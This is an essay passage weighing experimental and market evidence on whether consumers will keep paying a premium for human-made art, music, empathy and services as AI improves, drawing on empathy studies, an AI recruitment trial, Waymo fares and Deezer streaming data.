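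Imas doesn't say how many people bid, and his two accounts differ. In the interview with Patel, he described editions of one and 500. He said that edition size didn't affect the price of the AI print, but that the human print lost much of its value in the large edition because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. The bidders may instead have thought that an AI could always make another copy, which is a belief about supply rather than a preference for human work.

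The premium may also be smaller when people buy something mainly for enjoyment. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that ChatGPT had written it, and the others believed Brown had. Participants then made binding offers of how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

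Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, marking it down most for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But they offered only 0.2 cents less, or about 1 per cent, and offered to do almost as much typing. About 37 per cent of all participants said that they would pay more for human writing, but even in this group the AI label made almost no difference to the offers.

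The experiment could have missed a small effect. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so the drop in ratings should have reduced offers by only about 1.3 cents. People halfway through a story may also want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. Still, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work but none had to pay.

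The evidence from music is mixed. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (ProMarket, 2026), by Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement, describes two experiments from 2024. In one, labelling electronic dance music as AI-generated did not lower listeners' ratings. In the other, listeners heard pop and dance songs by people and by AI and liked the AI songs better, but learning that AI had made a song reduced their wish to hear it again and what they would pay for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect, possibly because they follow particular singers while dance listeners mostly want something to dance to. The article gives no sample sizes.

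Labels matter so much because people cannot reliably recognise AI work. In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and asked readers which ones people had made. The median reader got 60 per cent right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human*. Respondents thought their favourite picture was human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other respondents thought the same pictures were human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap was about as large when the favourite was an AI picture.

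Even among the readers most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent picked an AI-made picture as their favourite. In every group, whatever its opinion of AI art, between a third and two-fifths of respondents chose an AI picture that they believed a person had made. They wanted human art, but no artist would have earned anything from their choice.

People tend to assume that a person made the works they like, so an unlabelled poem or picture is not a neutral baseline. Someone who rates a picture lower after learning that AI made it may be withdrawing credit they had given to a human artist they imagined, and may not dislike AI at all.

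### Sympathy from a person or a machine

Care is a better test of Imas's argument than art, because it employs far more people. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described something emotional that had happened to them and received a reply. AI wrote the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written them found them more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading them. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

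The experimenters also had AI write different kinds of reply. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants rated replies that showed understanding almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI, but rated replies that shared their feelings or expressed care higher when they thought a person had written them. A general dislike of AI should have lowered the ratings of AI-labeled replies of every kind, so this suggests participants wanted somebody to feel something for them.

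In another part of the research, participants could get a reply from an AI immediately or wait for one from a person. Many waited, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks. Some chose to wait just to have a person read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. This is the clearest case of wanting a person as such, because a machine could not satisfy these participants by writing better replies.

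*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) comes closest to separating the wish for a human reply from beliefs about quality. Participants repeatedly chose between a reply from a human and one from AI, knowing which was which, and then rated the reply they received. In the first three studies they imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and in the fourth they described events from their own lives.

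| Participants | Number | Choices that went to the human | How much higher they rated AI replies (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online adults | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| Students | 196 | 58% | 0.83 |
| Students, with better human replies | 195 | 62% | 0.18 |
| Online adults, own experiences | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

People chose the human more often than the AI in all four studies, although they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and thought the AI had put in more effort. Quality seems to have mattered a little, since students chose the human most often when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other skilled writers. But the preference for the human was weak, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

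People seem to care less about whether a reply comes from a human when they are only observing the exchange. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare replies to other people's experiences. The participants preferred the AI's replies to those of crisis responders, even when they knew who had written what. An insurer or employer choosing a counselling service for other people might have the same preference.

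None of the sympathy experiments charged money for a human reply, though participants did have to wait for one. If talking to a person and talking to a machine were both free, about six in ten people who want someone to talk to might choose the person. If the machine costs £1 an hour and the person £30, some of those six will switch, but nobody knows how many. Those who still prefer a person would also need to be able to afford £30 an hour.

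However, the participants were choosing between AI and a stranger. Wenger and colleagues note that sympathy from somebody close might be worth more, although people could also form attachments to an AI they talk to often. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market in computer games, varying whether people helped make the games and what buyers knew about it. They write that familiarity between makers and buyers might bring out a preference for human work more effectively than disclosing how the work was made. If so, a nurse or teacher whom people see every week would benefit more than a writer they never meet.

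### When people choose the machine

In the largest experiment of this kind, Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent that identified itself as AI, or a choice between the two. Of those given the choice, 78 per cent chose the AI.

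Applicants interviewed by the AI were also more likely to get a job offer (9.73 per cent, against 8.70 per cent with human recruiters). They found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported sex discrimination (3.3 per cent, against 6.0 per cent). Only 5 per cent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

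According to Chicago Booth, the researchers think applicants may have chosen the AI because it seemed fairer, asked everyone similar questions and was available at any hour. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it, perhaps because they preferred not to struggle in front of a person. Human recruiters still decided whom to hire, and the applicants knew this. But an interview is a long conversation about a person's abilities and hopes, the kind of work people often assume customers will want a human to do. These applicants mostly wanted the job, and the interview was a step toward getting it.

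Some passengers have paid extra to travel without a driver. The price-comparison app Obi collected nearly 90,000 fares in San Francisco in spring 2025. A Waymo cost $20.43 on average, 31 per cent more than an Uber ($15.58) and 41 per cent more than a Lyft ($14.44). Tips to human drivers would close part of the gap, and some passengers were probably paying for the novelty or for a nicer car. Others may have paid to be alone. For them, a driver makes the ride less valuable, and they will have even more reason to choose a driverless car if fares fall.

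### Cafés, chess, cinemas and streaming

Starbucks seems to support the opposite conclusion. Imas describes how the company ran its cafés with fewer staff and more machines, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each café. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer.

However, a café can offer ceramic cups and comfortable seats without baristas. Customers may have valued the additional staff for serving them faster, clearing tables and correcting wrong orders, which the coffee machines could not do. The Starbucks case would be stronger evidence if customers still went there when a rival café offered equally good service from robots at a lower price.

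Chess programs play better than people and cost almost nothing to use. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself for a day, then played a hundred games against the best existing chess program without losing any. Spectators still prefer to watch people, so their preference doesn't depend on the quality of play. It supports few jobs, though, because millions of people can follow the same match.

Cinema musicians lost their jobs even though audiences went on listening to human musicians. Cinemas used to employ players to accompany silent films. When sound films arrived at the end of the 1920s, the American Federation of Musicians bought newspaper advertisements urging the public to reject "canned music", but the campaign did not bring the players back. Sound films let audiences hear the actors speak, which no live orchestra could offer, and one studio orchestra could record a film's music for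 every cinema in the country.

Figures from music streaming look like strong evidence that listeners avoid AI. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning they did not come from real listeners. If that rate still held, real listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45 per cent of all streams.

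But Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so most listeners rarely hear them. New tracks also compete with decades of familiar songs, and many new songs by people get hardly any listeners either. The low share therefore reflects Deezer's rules as much as its customers' tastes. To measure those tastes, Deezer could recommend AI and human songs equally often to randomly chosen listeners, show labels to half of those listeners, and count how often each group skips a song.

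The Deezer case shows that a company can protect human work by controlling what customers see, but human musicians would then depend on the company continuing to do so. According to ProMarket, artists and their labels receive about 70 per cent of streaming services' revenue, divided according to their share of streams. A service that made its own songs could keep more of that money, so it would have a reason to recommend those songs.

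### Whether the preference will last

Early signs suggest that people mind AI less than they did. The consultancy Baringa found that the share of American consumers who want to know whether AI created what they are watching or reading fell from 81 per cent in 2024 to about 75 per cent in a later survey. The share who want visible labels showing how much AI went into content fell from 69 to 57 per cent. More than half still said they would be uncomfortable with content that human creators had made with AI's help.

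These answers mostly concern dislike of AI, the reason most likely to weaken as people get used to AI. Wenger and colleagues cite evidence that good experiences with AI reduce people's aversion to it. Abel and Johnson, however, found that participants familiar with AI reacted to the label much as everyone else did.

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can stand in for a person. To defend this, he imagines an AI therapist that does everything the best human therapists do, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. He doubts that patients would insist on a human. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child far better medical care from an AI because it lacked "the human touch".

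Hardly any parent would choose a human doctor over a better machine, because parents take children to hospital to make them well. Their preference for a human doctor rests largely on a belief about quality, so it disappears once machines are better. This example is weak evidence about people who want company when they are dying, or about the participants who waited for a human reader. More compute improves a machine's reply, but these people were not asking for a reply. Restrepo similarly concedes at the end of his paper that people may continue to do hospitality work and live performance.

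Susskind doubts that tastes will stay as they are. He expects people to weigh the value of having a human do the work against the quality of the result, and to choose machines more often as they improve. The studies by Wenger and colleagues are consistent with this. Most participants chose a human reply over a slightly better one from a machine, but nobody has tested what they would choose if the machine's reply were far better.

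Imas suggested that evolution might instead strengthen the taste for human company, though he said he was not predicting this. Patel replied that it depends on how people reproduce in the future.

Even if Imas is right, selection works slowly. Suppose half the population has this taste, children always inherit it, and people who have it raise 10 per cent more children than people who don't. After one generation about 52 per cent have it, and reaching 80 per cent takes about 15 generations, or some 400 years. Customers switched to automated checkouts and online tax returns within a few decades. Selection would also favour people who want human partners and friends, but many of them already prefer to bank without talking to anyone.
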